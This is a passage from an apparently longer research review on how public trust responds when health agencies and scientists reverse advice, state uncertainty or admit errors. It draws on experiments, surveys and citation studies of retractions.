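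Politics is another possible explanation. Masks were a partisan issue in the United States by late 2020, and Rafkin and colleagues used statements by the president, whereas hardly anyone in Britain had a political stake in the length of an antibiotic course. Lyons and colleagues expected more resistance to changes on contentious subjects such as vaccine schedules. The German experiment is some evidence against this explanation. Hartmann and colleagues tested whether a change would do less harm if it had scientific support and came from an apolitical authority, and the government still lost credibility.

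The new antibiotics advice was also easy to like because it requires less of patients than the old advice did, whereas nearly all the pandemic changes required people to take more precautions. Before reading anything, 53% of the British participants leaned towards the view that taking antibiotics for longer than necessary increases resistance, and only 30% towards the view that stopping early does. The reversal therefore meant that experts now agreed with many of them. Yet people who had held the opposite view accepted the new advice just as readily, so prior agreement cannot be the whole explanation. Deference to experts mattered more, since people who thought they knew better than doctors about taking medicine hardly responded to the new advice.

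These experiments differ in all of these ways, and also in country, year and the number of changes that people read about. To choose between the explanations, a study would have to vary one factor at a time, for example by having the same agency announce one change that makes life easier and another that makes it harder. Gretton and colleagues point out that none of their passages described a move towards less caution. They suspect that people may be more forgiving of an adviser who starts strict and later relaxes the rules.

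Although their ratings held steady, the British participants became less willing to follow other medical guidelines and slightly less inclined to carry out a recommendation that might later change. Trust can also change without a matching change in intentions. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* describes an experiment with about 1,700 people that changed trust in science by 0.7 points on average, more than any reversal here did. People with higher trust were no more willing to keep their distance or wash their hands, and they were slightly less willing to wear masks or be vaccinated. An adviser's ratings therefore don't reliably predict whether people will keep following its advice.

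### The CDC's new statement on vaccines and autism

Böhm and colleagues (2026), in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, studied a real reversal, the CDC's change of position on vaccines and autism in November 2025. They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, one group read the agency's earlier statement that vaccines and autism are not linked. Another read the new version, which says that studies have not ruled out a link and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting one. The third read neither.

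People who read the new version judged vaccines to be riskier and were less inclined to get recommended vaccinations. They also trusted the CDC less and were more prone to conspiracy-based reasoning. The effects were similar whatever their politics. Outside the experiment, responses have differed more by party. A poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), taken after the government changed the childhood vaccine schedule in January, found that the share of Democrats who trust the CDC for vaccine information had dropped by nine percentage points in recent months, to 55%. Among Republicans it was 43%. Unlike participants in an experiment, who all read the same text, people ordinarily hear about a change from sources they have chosen, which often also tell them whether the change is good or bad.

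The experiment shows that the content of new advice can damage an adviser's credibility even when readers are not reminded of the old advice. If the new advice is poorly supported, announcing it openly will not fix that. The experiment does not measure the damage done by a reversal, because the groups read different statements and the researchers did not present the two to anyone as old and new advice. The new statement also accuses health authorities of ignoring evidence, and an agency that publishes such an accusation can expect to lose trust even if it has never said anything else.

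In a statement from the University of Copenhagen (2026), one of the researchers, Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, said health authorities should document new messages openly, match them carefully to the existing evidence and, where possible, test them before release. The results support the advice on testing and evidence. The advice on open documentation may also be sound, but the experiment did not vary whether the CDC disclosed its edit, so it provides no evidence on that point.

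### No direct test of open against quiet reversal

None of these experiments compares a change that the adviser announced with one that the adviser made quietly and somebody else later discovered. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments from June and September 2021, before and after the CDC returned to recommending indoor masks for vaccinated people. However, it tested the value of telling people what the CDC recommended at the time, not how the CDC had handled the change.

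Gretton and colleagues' passages come nearest to comparing an open reversal with a quiet one, though they were written for another purpose. Some people read that officials had recommended masks months ago and still did, with no mention of the earlier advice against masks. That is roughly the impression a quiet reversal leaves if nobody notices it. Others read what the old advice was, that it had changed and what the advice was now, which covers most of an open reversal apart from the reason. On this reading, openness lowered trustworthiness by 0.38 points in the second study, compared with a quiet reversal that is never found out.

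It is still unclear how much trust an agency loses when people discover a quiet reversal. An experiment could measure this by adding a third group, who would first read only the new advice and then learn from a journalist or a web archive that the agency had removed its old advice without comment. Without that measurement, the choice between an open and a quiet reversal depends on guesswork. If discovery lowered trustworthiness by one point, a quiet reversal would do less damage on average than an open one whenever the chance of discovery was below 38%. With a two-point drop, the threshold would be 19%.

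A good explanation would lower these thresholds further. Authorities who gave forewarning and then changed their advice scored 5.08 for trustworthiness, only 0.09 below those who gave no warning and whose advice seemed never to have changed. If that held outside the experiment, and being exposed lowered trust by one point, hiding a reversal would preserve more trust only if the chance of discovery was under 9%. The German results suggest that most explanations will not work that well, so the true figure is probably between 9% and the thresholds above.

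## Experiments on warning of uncertainty and admitting error

Besides giving a general advance warning, an adviser can say how sure it is of a particular piece of advice. If that advice turns out to be wrong, the adviser can admit the mistake or defend what it said. Researchers have tested both choices, mostly with fictional officials and scientists.

### Sounding certain and being contradicted

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine on the news. They ran the experiment in November 2020, before real figures on the vaccines were widely known. In one version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective, would significantly drive down infections and would allow the government to lift restrictions.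 In the other, the representative said that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that the vaccine would "hopefully" drive down infections. All participants then read that a week later they had looked up the most reliable research and found that the vaccine was nearer 40% effective.

Right after the announcement, the two groups trusted the representative equally. Trust fell in both groups when they read about the research, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version. Their trust ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the other group's. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and psychologists usually call a gap of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium. Willingness to get vaccinated also fell further among people who had heard the confident version, though the final gap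 between the groups was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.072).

The cautious representative was also wrong, since 40% lies outside the range of 50% to 70%. An adviser can apparently keep some trust by admitting that the data are limited, even if the stated range proves too narrow. However, the two announcements differed in several ways. The confident one also promised an end to restrictions, and participants may have resented that promise more than the lack of a range.

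The contradiction in this experiment came from outside research, so nobody reversed any advice. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested something closer to a reversal in *When evidence changes* (2024). Their 800 participants read a statement from an invented public health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. The authority expressed no uncertainty, uncertainty without a reason, or uncertainty with one of two reasons: the estimate was imprecise because few people had received the vaccine so far, or patient records were incomplete. Participants then learned that new data showed a link, so the statement was no longer correct.

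In Dries's experiment, the authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty did no apparent harm. In the Undark interview *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), she called the experiment a "very artificial setup". She thought it reasonable to believe that more candour would have preserved some trust during the pandemic, but said her study could not show this.

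Batteux and colleagues point to similar results outside medicine. After a terrorist attack, people blamed intelligence forecasters less if the forecasts had acknowledged uncertainty. When predictions of financial returns failed, investors trusted forecasters less if they had not mentioned uncertainty, although the investors did not pull out of the investment. Geological forecasts showed no evidence of a difference.

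Cautious wording probably recovers only part of the trust an adviser loses by being wrong. In a preliminary test in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, people read real statements that scientists had made during the pandemic. One group read statements that later proved mostly correct, and the other read statements by the same scientists that proved mostly incorrect. The second group's trust in science was 0.74 standard deviations lower, more than twice the gap in the British vaccine experiment. They also rated scientists' integrity 0.69 standard deviations lower, though a mistaken statement need not be dishonest.

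### What caution costs when the advice holds up

Most advice is never reversed, so an adviser who always mentions uncertainty usually won't need the protection. Many researchers have tested whether mentioning uncertainty reduces trust in these cases. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies that compared messages with and without stated uncertainty. They found no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually showed no effect. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws.

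The kind of uncertainty may matter more than whether an adviser mentions it. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations, while reporting that experts disagreed slightly lowered it, by 0.12.

The wording used to convey uncertainty also affects trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Trust in the report's writers was almost the same with a numerical range added to the main figure (4.58) as without one (4.55). Adding only that the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower" lowered trust in the writers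 to 4.19, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations. In a second experiment, vague wording again reduced trust in the number, but not in its source.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when caution is worthwhile. Suppose that vague wording causes a loss of 0.28 if the advice holds up, and that caution prevents a loss of 0.34, as in the British vaccine experiment, if it doesn't. Vague wording is then worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong is above about 45% (0.28 / (0.28 + 0.34)). A numerical range caused no measurable loss, so it would be worthwhile even if the chance of being wrong were small. The two numbers come from different experiments, and Batteux and colleagues' cautious announcement contained a range as well as vague phrases. But the comparison suggests that an adviser should give a range where the evidence allows one.

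An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) first asked Americans what they believed about vaccine safety or extreme weather. They then randomly assigned people to read evidence for or against a claim, with or without an explanation of why the evidence was uncertain. In the first study, 601 people read either that COVID-19 vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that they were not. In the second, 1,001 people read either that hurricanes had become more frequent in the United States since 1900 or that they had not.

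People trusted a source more when its evidence matched what they already believed, but this effect was much weaker when the source admitted uncertainty. In the hurricane study, each additional standard deviation of agreement between the evidence and a person's beliefs raised trust by 0.46 standard deviations when the source mentioned no uncertainty, but by only 0.05 when it did. People who doubted the evidence trusted the source more if it admitted uncertainty, while people who welcomed the evidence trusted it less. This happened at both ends of the range of opinion, not only among climate sceptics.

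Van der Bles and colleagues found no such dependence on prior beliefs. Dries and colleagues suggest that the messages in those experiments weren't controversial enough to reveal it, which is plausible, since few people have strong feelings about the margin of error in an unemployment figure. If Dries and colleagues are right, a community that both studies a risk and campaigns on it will get misleading feedback about caution. Its closest readers tend to agree with it already and like caution least. Sceptics, whom it most needs to persuade, would respond better to caution but are less likely to say so.

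Among participants who thought vaccines were safe, those who read a cautious denial of the link to facial paralysis were also more likely to believe in the link than those who read a flat denial. The cautious source was therefore less persuasive, which is a disadvantage for a campaign but the right result if the evidence is weak. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, advise health communicators to consider long-term effects, which may differ from short-term ones, and to point out when uncertainty reflects a growing body of evidence.

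### Admitting an error

Whether admitting a mistake appears to help depends largely on the comparison. An adviser who admits an error may look better than one who denies it, but no better than one who says nothing. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) tested both comparisons in *No harm in being self-corrective*.

In their first experiment, 337 German speakers read an invented interview with a psychologist, Dr Romberg. Without being asked, Romberg said either that he now doubted an old study of his because he could see its weaknesses, or that it had no weaknesses. Admitting the weaknesses, compared with denying them, raised his combined rating for integrity and benevolence but had no detectable effect on his perceived expertise or on the credibility of his future research.

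The second experiment used another invented psychologist and added a version in which he said nothing about doubts. The figures below come from 288 people.

| Average rating (1–6) | Denied any doubt | Said nothing | Admitted doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Integrity and benevolence | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Denial did worse on every measure, and the differences between admission and silence were small enough to be due to chance. If the experiment had compared only admission and denial, admission would have looked like a way to gain trust. With silence included, admission looks harmless, which is a weaker argument for openness but still a useful one. Gretton and colleagues' pandemic passages suggested that openness does some harm compared with a change that nobody notices. One possible reason for the difference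 is that the psychologist's doubts were about the best size for a working group, so his advice had not put readers' health at risk, as advice against masks could have.

In the first experiment, the psychologist's plans for reform mattered more than whether he admitted weaknesses. The interviewer asked whether he would adopt reforms such as sharing his data. He scored 4.84 for integrity and benevolence when he denied any weakness but promised to adopt many of the reforms, and 3.83 when he admitted weaknesses but refused the reforms. Promising some reforms worked about as well as promising many. Readers could not find out whether he kept his word, though, and an organisation that promised better procedures and then did nothing could expect to be received less favourably the next time.

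Admitting an error can also harm credibility. Altenmüller and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment, apparently the one that Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme published in 2016, in which readers credited a science blogger who admitted an error with more integrity and benevolence, but less expertise, than one who did not. The error was an overgeneralised claim in a blog post, and Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen it as a careless mistake that could happen again, whereas the psychologist's doubts showed that he had learned something. This fits the earlier worked example, in which correcting an error on an easy question made an adviser look less competent.

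Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults about a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result. Participants rated X's ability and ethics, then rated X again after each of several possible events. The table shows how far four of these events moved the ratings, in standard deviations.

| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
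|---|---|---|
| Another researcher confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to repeat the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to repeat the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on without checking the result | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing the failure raised participants' ratings of X's ability as much as being proved right did, and raised their ratings of X's ethics more. Participants also became less confident that the original result was true, so they judged the claim separately from the person who made it. An adviser who withdraws bad advice would want people to respond this way.

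The second and third rows also come closest in these experiments to comparing an open reversal with a concealed one that people find out about. In both cases X alone discovered the problem, and participants knew what X had done with it. The gap between publishing and dismissing was 0.60 for ability and 0.73 for ethics. The comparison is inexact because X dismissed the evidence instead of quietly dropping the claim. The participants also rated all the events, which made the contrast between good and bad conduct hard to miss. In ordinary life, people rarely get to compare an adviser's conduct with a better alternative.

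In other versions, a second researcher failed to repeat X's result. X's ratings fell, particularly if X criticised the new study, but rose above their starting point if X agreed that the original result might be wrong or ran another study to find out why the results differed. An adviser faced with contrary evidence from critics therefore doesn't have to choose immediately between conceding and defending its advice. Announcing a proper investigation may protect its reputation in the meantime, as long as it then carries one out.

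In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published researchers to judge a fellow scientist in an imagined scenario. An independent laboratory had tried twice to reproduce the scientist's well-known finding and failed both times. The scientist then wrote online either "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or "I still think the effect is real". Because the failure was already widely known in the scenario, the experiment can't show whether scientists should admit errors that nobody else has noticed.

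On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean a worse reputation, scientists who admitted the error scored 2.09 and those who denied it scored 2.38. Admitting the error mainly improved opinions of the original finding and of the person as a scientist, and made no clear difference to whether others would want to work with them.

Some participants imagined instead that the failed finding was their own, and predicted how other scientists would react. They expected an average score of 2.87, much worse than the 2.24 that participants gave to someone else in the same position. They also expected admitting the error to make hardly any difference. Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage of a failed replication. They may be right, but the participants who rated someone else were reporting what they themselves would do, and may have described themselves as more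 forgiving than they are.

An adviser who concedes too easily may still lose respect. Fetterman and Sassenberg cite experiments from the 1970s in which onlookers thought less of people who quickly conceded a brief argument, though those who had persuaded them thought more of them. An agency that reverses its advice at the first criticism might likewise please its critics but worry everyone else.

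### Positions first presented as moral

The scientists in these experiments changed their minds about facts. Safety organisations also take moral positions, for example that nobody has the right to impose a certain risk on the public. *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt, 2017) reports 15 studies, with more than 5,500 participants in total, on leaders who abandon moral positions.

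Kreps, Laurin and Merritt compared leaders who had first defended a position on moral grounds with leaders who had defended it on practical grounds. When both changed their minds, participants saw those who had made the moral argument as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. Participants who disagreed with the new position judged them most harshly, but even those who fully agreed with it thought them hypocritical. The researchers also tested several justifications a leader might give. Citing a personally transformative experience, or blaming outside circumstances, made leaders look somewhat more courageous but no less hypocritical.

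A likely reason is that moral positions depend less on facts than positions based on risks and benefits. If an agency advises against a drug because the risks outweigh the benefits, everyone can see what evidence would change its advice. If it says that giving people the drug would be wrong, it seems to promise that no new trial will matter. Moral language may win support when an organisation first takes a position, but it prevents the organisation from using new evidence to excuse a later reversal.

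In the experiments on admitting error, participants reward a psychologist who doubts an old study, which is what people expect scientists to do. But a moral commitment is worth announcing because people expect the leader to keep it, and dropping it breaks that expectation. If an organisation does research and also makes promises, the goodwill it earns by correcting its research may not extend to abandoning its promises.

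### From invented advisers to real ones

In the experiments on psychologists' doubts and failed replications, scientists who admitted a problem had better reputations overall than those who denied it. This held whether the judges were other scientists or members of the public, and whether or not someone else had exposed the problem. The results for the science blogger and for people who quickly conceded an argument show that admission can still have drawbacks. The experiments also share several weaknesses that could make people look more forgiving than they are.

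Nearly all the advisers in these experiments were invented, so they had no track record. Dries, Schneider and colleagues found the same in most of the 28 studies they pooled. A real agency's audience already has an opinion of it. For example, before their experiment began, Batteux and colleagues' participants rated their trust in the British government's handling of the pandemic at an average of 2.13 out of 5. Participants in these experiments also had nothing at stake, because none had followed the advice and suffered for it.

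Participants in these experiments also read the correction in the same sitting as the original statement, even when the story set the two a week apart, so they could easily remember that the adviser had sounded cautious. In practice, months may go by, and people may hear the advice second-hand from a headline that leaves out the range, so a cautious adviser can look as if it had been certain all along.

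The participants were also unusually likely to know that scientists revise their findings. Undark describes those in the heart inflammation experiment as mostly young, educated and used to the internet. In Altenmüller and colleagues' second experiment, 90% were students or graduates. Fetterman and Sassenberg recruited mostly through social media and professional mailing lists, and almost half of their participants placed themselves one step from "hardcore replicator" on a five-point scale. People with less interest in research may see a correction simply as proof that the experts were wrong.

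A larger experiment could settle some of this. In *How does the communication of scientific uncertainty in times of changing evidence*, Steinert, Sternberg and Sudharsanan (2024) registered a plan to survey 4,000 to 5,000 people in each of three countries. Participants imagine a pandemic in 2030 in which the World Health Organization first tells everyone to boil their tap water, then three months later tells them to wash their hands and disinfect surfaces instead. One group reads confident messages both times, and another reads messages that admit uncertainty both times. The third reads a confident message, then one that admits uncertainty and attributes the change to new evidence. The third group is the most relevant to an organisation that has already overstated its case, because it tests whether admitting uncertainty still helps when the organisation does so only after changing its advice.

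## Whether distrust spreads from one reversal to a whole field

A reversal may also reduce trust in advisers who have not changed their own advice. People who read about the antibiotics reversal, for example, became less inclined to follow medical guidelines on other subjects. If this happens often, reversals do damage that does not show up in the ratings of the organisation responsible.

Communication researchers have looked for this spread of distrust among people who read contradictory news about diet and health. Economists have looked for it among scientists by counting citations to work related to retracted papers, which are papers that journals have formally withdrawn.

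### From contradictory news to doubts about exercise

The communication researchers propose a chain of effects. A newspaper reader learns that red wine protects the heart, and later that it raises the risk of breast cancer, so she becomes confused about what to eat and drink. Her confusion turns into backlash, a negative feeling towards nutrition advice and research in general. In the last step, called carryover, she pays less attention even to advice that hardly any scientist disputes, such as to exercise and eat vegetables.

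Nagler (2014), in *Adverse outcomes associated with media exposure to contradictory nutrition messages*, used a national survey of 631 Americans to examine whether doubt spreads from contradictory nutrition messages to other health advice. According to InSight+ (2014), an Australian medical news site, 72% reported medium or high exposure to contradictory information on four topics, including wine, fish and coffee. Those who reported more exposure were more confused about which foods were best, and more likely to believe that nutrition scientists keep changing their minds. People with these beliefs were more doubtful about health advice in general, including advice on exercise.

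Everyone answered once, so the survey cannot show whether the distrust or the exposure to contradictions came first. Someone who already has a low opinion of nutrition scientists may be more likely to notice and remember when they contradict each other. Nagler adjusted for people's general mistrust, which removes part of this problem. But the survey still measured exposure by what people remembered, and a confused person may remember more contradictions than an unconfused one who read the same newspapers.

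Lee, Nagler and Wang (2018) surveyed Americans in three waves so they could check whether exposure came before confusion. According to Vijaykumar, Mcneill and Simpson's (2021) summary of the results in *Associations between conflicting nutrition information, nutrition confusion and backlash among consumers*, exposure to contradictions on television and in print predicted confusion, confusion predicted backlash, and people with more backlash ate less fruit and vegetables. The order of events makes reverse causation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a worrying diagnosis that leads someone both to read more about food and to feel more confused about it.

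Vijaykumar and colleagues then surveyed 676 people in the UK, once each, and the results fit the chain less consistently. People who had seen contradictions on television or in online news were more confused. Backlash was higher among those who had heard contradictions from health professionals, but lower among those who had seen them on social media or health websites. If contradiction alone caused backlash, the source should not reverse the effect. People who browse health websites may already like health research more. The measure of backlash was also weak, because the researchers had to drop two of its five questions whose answers did not fit with the rest.

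### Which links survive random assignment

For *Confusion and nutritional backlash from news media exposure to contradictory information* (2019), Clark, Nagler and Niederdeppe randomly assigned American adults to groups in February 2018 and gave all but one group two short newspaper articles based on real reports. Some people read one article on the risks of a low-carbohydrate diet and one on the risks of a low-fat diet, in either order. Others read two articles that criticised the same diet. A comparison group read about the dangers of smoking and sunburn, and another read nothing. Counting the two reading orders separately, the six conditions had about 150 people each. The table shows average answers on scales from 1 to 5.

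| What people read | Confusion | Backlash | Intention to eat a low-fat diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One article against each diet | 3.15 | 2.93 | 2.43 |
| Two articles against low-fat diets | 2.85 | 2.88 | 2.05 |
| Two articles against low-carbohydrate diets | 2.64 | 2.80 | 2.58 |
| Two articles on smoking and sun | 2.17 | 2.50 | 2.84 |
| Nothing | 2.45 | 2.63 | 2.93 |

Compared with reading nothing, reading contradictory articles raised confusion by 0.70 points (about 0.74 standard deviations) and backlash by 0.30 points (about 0.48 standard deviations). Contradictory articles also caused more confusion than articles that agreed, but backlash differed by at most 0.13 points between the two, which could be due to chance. Most of the backlash therefore came from reading criticism of a popular diet, whether or not the articles contradicted each other.

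Clark and colleagues suggest an explanation. Officials had promoted low-fat diets for decades, so two articles against them agreed with each other but contradicted what readers had heard for much of their lives. If so, the second row of the table is the closest to a reversal. Those articles raised backlash by 0.25 points compared with reading nothing, almost as much as two articles that contradicted each other did.

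The effects are probably smaller among ordinary readers. Clark and colleagues excluded about a tenth of their participants, mainly for spending ten seconds or less on an article, and many people read the news that quickly. The experiment also did not test whether the effects carry over to other advice, because it asked only about intentions to follow the two diets in dispute.

Rothman, Nagler and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information on Responses*. In the summer of 2020, they showed a representative sample of nearly 3,000 American adults news stories and social media posts on six health topics, including breast cancer screening and carbohydrates. Participants saw such material twice over a month. One group saw stories that contained conflict over evidence or guidance, and another saw the same stories without the conflict. At least a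 week after the second viewing, participants judged advertisements from real campaigns for fruit and vegetables, physical activity and bowel cancer screening, topics on which scientists broadly agree.

People who had seen the conflict resisted the advertisements more and thought less of the behaviours they promoted. This is the best evidence of carryover. The delay rules out a passing mood as the explanation, and the advertisements dealt with different subjects from most of the news. However, six topics on two occasions is much more exposure than one organisation's reversal, and people who dislike an advertisement may not stop eating vegetables.

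According to Medical Xpress' *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces receptivity to recommended health behavior* (2021), backlash explained most of the carryover. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the carryover itself, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw conflicting information but could not randomly assign backlash. People who are easily annoyed by health research may be just as easily annoyed by health advertisements.

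In a study of 2,716 people, *Vulnerability to the Effects of Conflicting Health Information*, Nagler, Vogel and colleagues (2023) found that neither greater research literacy nor lower trust in the news media protected people from carryover. Conflicting information may also shrink the audience for later corrections. In a randomised study of 3,920 people, described in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Conflicting messages lower people's desire to share and seek health information*, those who saw conflicting information were less willing to look for health information or pass it on.

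Other attempts to reproduce the whole chain have been less successful. In the doctoral dissertation *Cascade of confusion*, Jesch (2023) tried to explain why the chain appears in surveys but not consistently in experiments. Jesch first gave 200 American adults a research brief on the benefits of e-cigarettes, one on the risks, both or neither. People who read both were not unusually confused, but those who read only about the risks were less confused than everyone else, perhaps because a simple warning matched what they already believed.

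In a later experiment with 700 people, conflicting messages raised confusion, backlash and negative feelings compared with neutral ones, but lowered intentions to follow unfamiliar health recommendations only marginally. Jesch also surveyed another 700 people and found that those who reported more exposure to conflict were more inclined to follow health advice, both familiar and new. This is probably because people who care about their health read more about it and do more to look after it. The same interest could distort any survey on this subject, including those that seem to support the chain.

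Randomized experiments therefore provide good evidence that contradictory news causes confusion, and fairly good evidence that it causes backlash. One large experiment also found that it leads people to ignore undisputed advice, but other results are weaker or inconsistent. The amount of exposure may explain the difference, since Jesch's participants read far less conflicting material than Rothman and colleagues' did. If so, distrust is likely to spread to undisputed advice mainly in fields that contradict themselves repeatedly.

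### A change of mind and a quarrel among experts

Most of this research concerns conflicting advice in the news, which includes both one adviser changing earlier advice and several advisers disagreeing at the same time. Only the first is a reversal, and the public may react to the two quite differently.

In *Conflict among experts in health recommendations and corresponding public trust*, Mainous, Sharma and colleagues (2024) could separate changing advice from conflicting advice because a 2022 US government survey had asked about both. The 5,842 respondents said how often expert health recommendations seemed to change over time and how often they seemed to conflict with one another. Respondents also said how much they would trust information about cancer from various sources. The table shows the percentage who trusted each source "some" or "a lot".

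| Source | Advice often changes | Advice seldom changes | Experts often conflict | Experts seldom conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 84% | 86% | 83% | 87% |
| Government health agencies | 68% | 76% | 61% | 82% |

The paper's abstract gives trust as 65% for agencies whose advice often changes and 82% for those whose advice does not, but those figures are closer to the paper's results for conflict. Trust in doctors was about 95% whether or not people thought that advice often changed.

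The share of people who trusted government agencies was eight percentage points lower among those who saw frequent change and 21 points lower among those who saw frequent conflict. People who see one often tend to see the other often too, so Mainous and colleagues put both into one statistical model, along with age, sex, race, education, income and trust in social media. In that model, the odds of trusting government agencies were 2.86 times as high among people who seldom saw conflict as among those who often did. The same ratio for change was 1.55 when the model left out conflict, but 0.95, or practically no difference, when conflict was included.

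The public seems to mind disagreement among experts much more than it minds changes in advice, which may reassure an adviser who needs to reverse its advice. But the estimate for change is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.46, so a moderate effect is still possible. The model may also understate the damage reversals do, because it holds perceived disagreement constant, and reversals may be one reason people think experts disagree.

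In a conference poster on the same survey, *Cancer Prevention Amid Conflicting Health Information*, Fakhari, Iles and colleagues found that people who often saw experts disagree had 49% higher odds of believing that everything causes cancer and 33% higher odds of believing that there are too many recommendations to know which to follow. People who often saw advice change had no detectable increase in either belief. Because the poster draws on the same respondents, it extends the earlier finding to other attitudes but does not confirm it independently.

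Reverse causation is a serious problem in both analyses, since a person who already distrusts the CDC may see every routine update as another reversal. Politics could also cause both the distrust and the impression of constant change. The survey took place between March and November 2022, when many respondents were probably thinking of the pandemic. If annoyance over masks lowered their trust in government information about cancer, that would be an example of distrust spreading, but nobody asked respondents which changes they had in mind.

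Mainous and colleagues attribute the steady trust in doctors to personal relationships. That is plausible, and it would mean that distrust of distant institutions need not extend to the people who pass on their advice. But the measure could also have missed a decline. It counts "some" and "a lot" together as high trust, so it would not detect a patient's move from "a lot" to "some". With 95% already in the high group, there was also little room for differences.

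The distinction between change and conflict matters because a reversal usually creates conflict for a while. When an agency changes its advice, it contradicts every other body that still gives the old advice, as well as its own old leaflets and web pages. If the agency announces the change, people know which version is current. If it doesn't, a reader who finds both versions may conclude that the experts cannot agree, an impression that was associated with much lower trust in the 2022 survey.

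### What a retraction does to neighbouring research

Unlike surveys and most experiments, which record what people say, citation records show what scientists do when they learn that a published finding was wrong. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) collected 1,104 biomedical papers that journals had retracted by 2009. For each, they used the subject keywords in PubMed, the main database of medical research, to find earlier papers on closely related topics by entirely different authors. They then compared citations to these papers with citations to the articles printed next to them in the same journal issues.

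After a retraction, citations to related papers fell by 5.7% relative to the comparison articles, while the retracted papers lost 69%. The loss per related paper was much smaller, but each retracted paper had about 60 related papers on average. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that a typical affected field lost 75 citations in total, equivalent to losing one of its most successful papers. The loss grew over time, with no sign of recovery.

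The effect on related papers depended heavily on whether the retraction cast doubt on the findings. Papers retracted for reasons that left their findings valid, such as the publisher printing an article twice, lost 38% of their citations, but related papers had no detectable loss. Related papers lost 8.7% of their citations when the retracted findings were in doubt and 6.2% when they were clearly invalid.

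Among the retractions with invalid findings, the loss also depended on whether anyone had meant to deceive. Related papers lost 7.8% after intentional deception and, on average, nothing after an honest mistake. This result is encouraging for organisations that make honest errors. It is also surprising, because scientists who had built on a false finding would have the same reasons to reconsider whatever its cause.

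Azoulay and colleagues consider two explanations for the spread. The first is that scientists may learn that a line of research is less promising than they had thought. This happened when Jan-Hendrik Schön's results on organic electronics were exposed as fraudulent and later work suggested that the claimed effect was impossible, so it was sensible to avoid the subject. The second is that scientists may fear for their own reputations if they stay in a tainted field. In a 2005 paper that turned out to be fraudulent, the South Korean biologist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Researchers avoided all of the paper's ideas, although a Harvard team showed in 2007 that some of its lesser claims were useful.

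Both the difference between fraud and honest error and the behaviour of scientists in industry suggest that reputation plays a part. Industry scientists have less reason to worry about academic status, and they reacted much less to retractions. Azoulay and colleagues nonetheless said in an earlier version of the paper that they could not rule out learning. Distrust may also fail to spread after an honest error because the person who made it can usually say exactly what went wrong, such as a contaminated sample, and readers can then check whether other work has the same fault. After a fraud, it is harder to know what else to doubt.

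Azoulay therefore argues in Science 2.0's *Should scientists handle retractions differently?* that journals should help readers understand the reasons for each retraction. Retraction notices vary from a single line to a full explanation. When a notice gives no reason, readers have to guess whether the cause was error or fraud, and if they mistake an honest error for fraud, they may distrust related papers too.

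Citations to papers related to a retracted one fell by 14.4% in fields where an unusually large share of the papers was recent, compared with 3.4% elsewhere. Citations to papers that had built directly on the retracted one fell by 14.8%, while citations to older papers it had cited rose by 6.1%, apparently because researchers returned to work they considered more reliable. Fewer new papers appeared in affected fields, and funding from the US National Institutes of Health fell even more sharply. A scandal may therefore do more harm to a young field in which everyone builds on the same few results than to an old one with many independent lines of work.

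Citations are an imperfect measure of trust. Authors may leave out a citation for tactical reasons, and scientists can judge whether a related paper is sound better than most of the public can. When non-specialists hear that "a nutrition study" was wrong, their distrust may therefore spread more widely and less accurately.

### Whether owning up protects an author's other work

A retraction also casts doubt on its authors' earlier work. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found that when a faculty member had a paper retracted, citations to that person's earlier, unretracted papers fell by 10% on average relative to those of comparable scientists. They point out that Bayes' rule would predict this drop if colleagues concluded that the author's work had always been mediocre.

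According to the abstract quoted by Blattman, a development economist, the loss after fraud was larger for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones, but there was no evidence of a difference after honest mistakes. An organisation with a high reputation may therefore lose more by appearing dishonest than by making an honest mistake.

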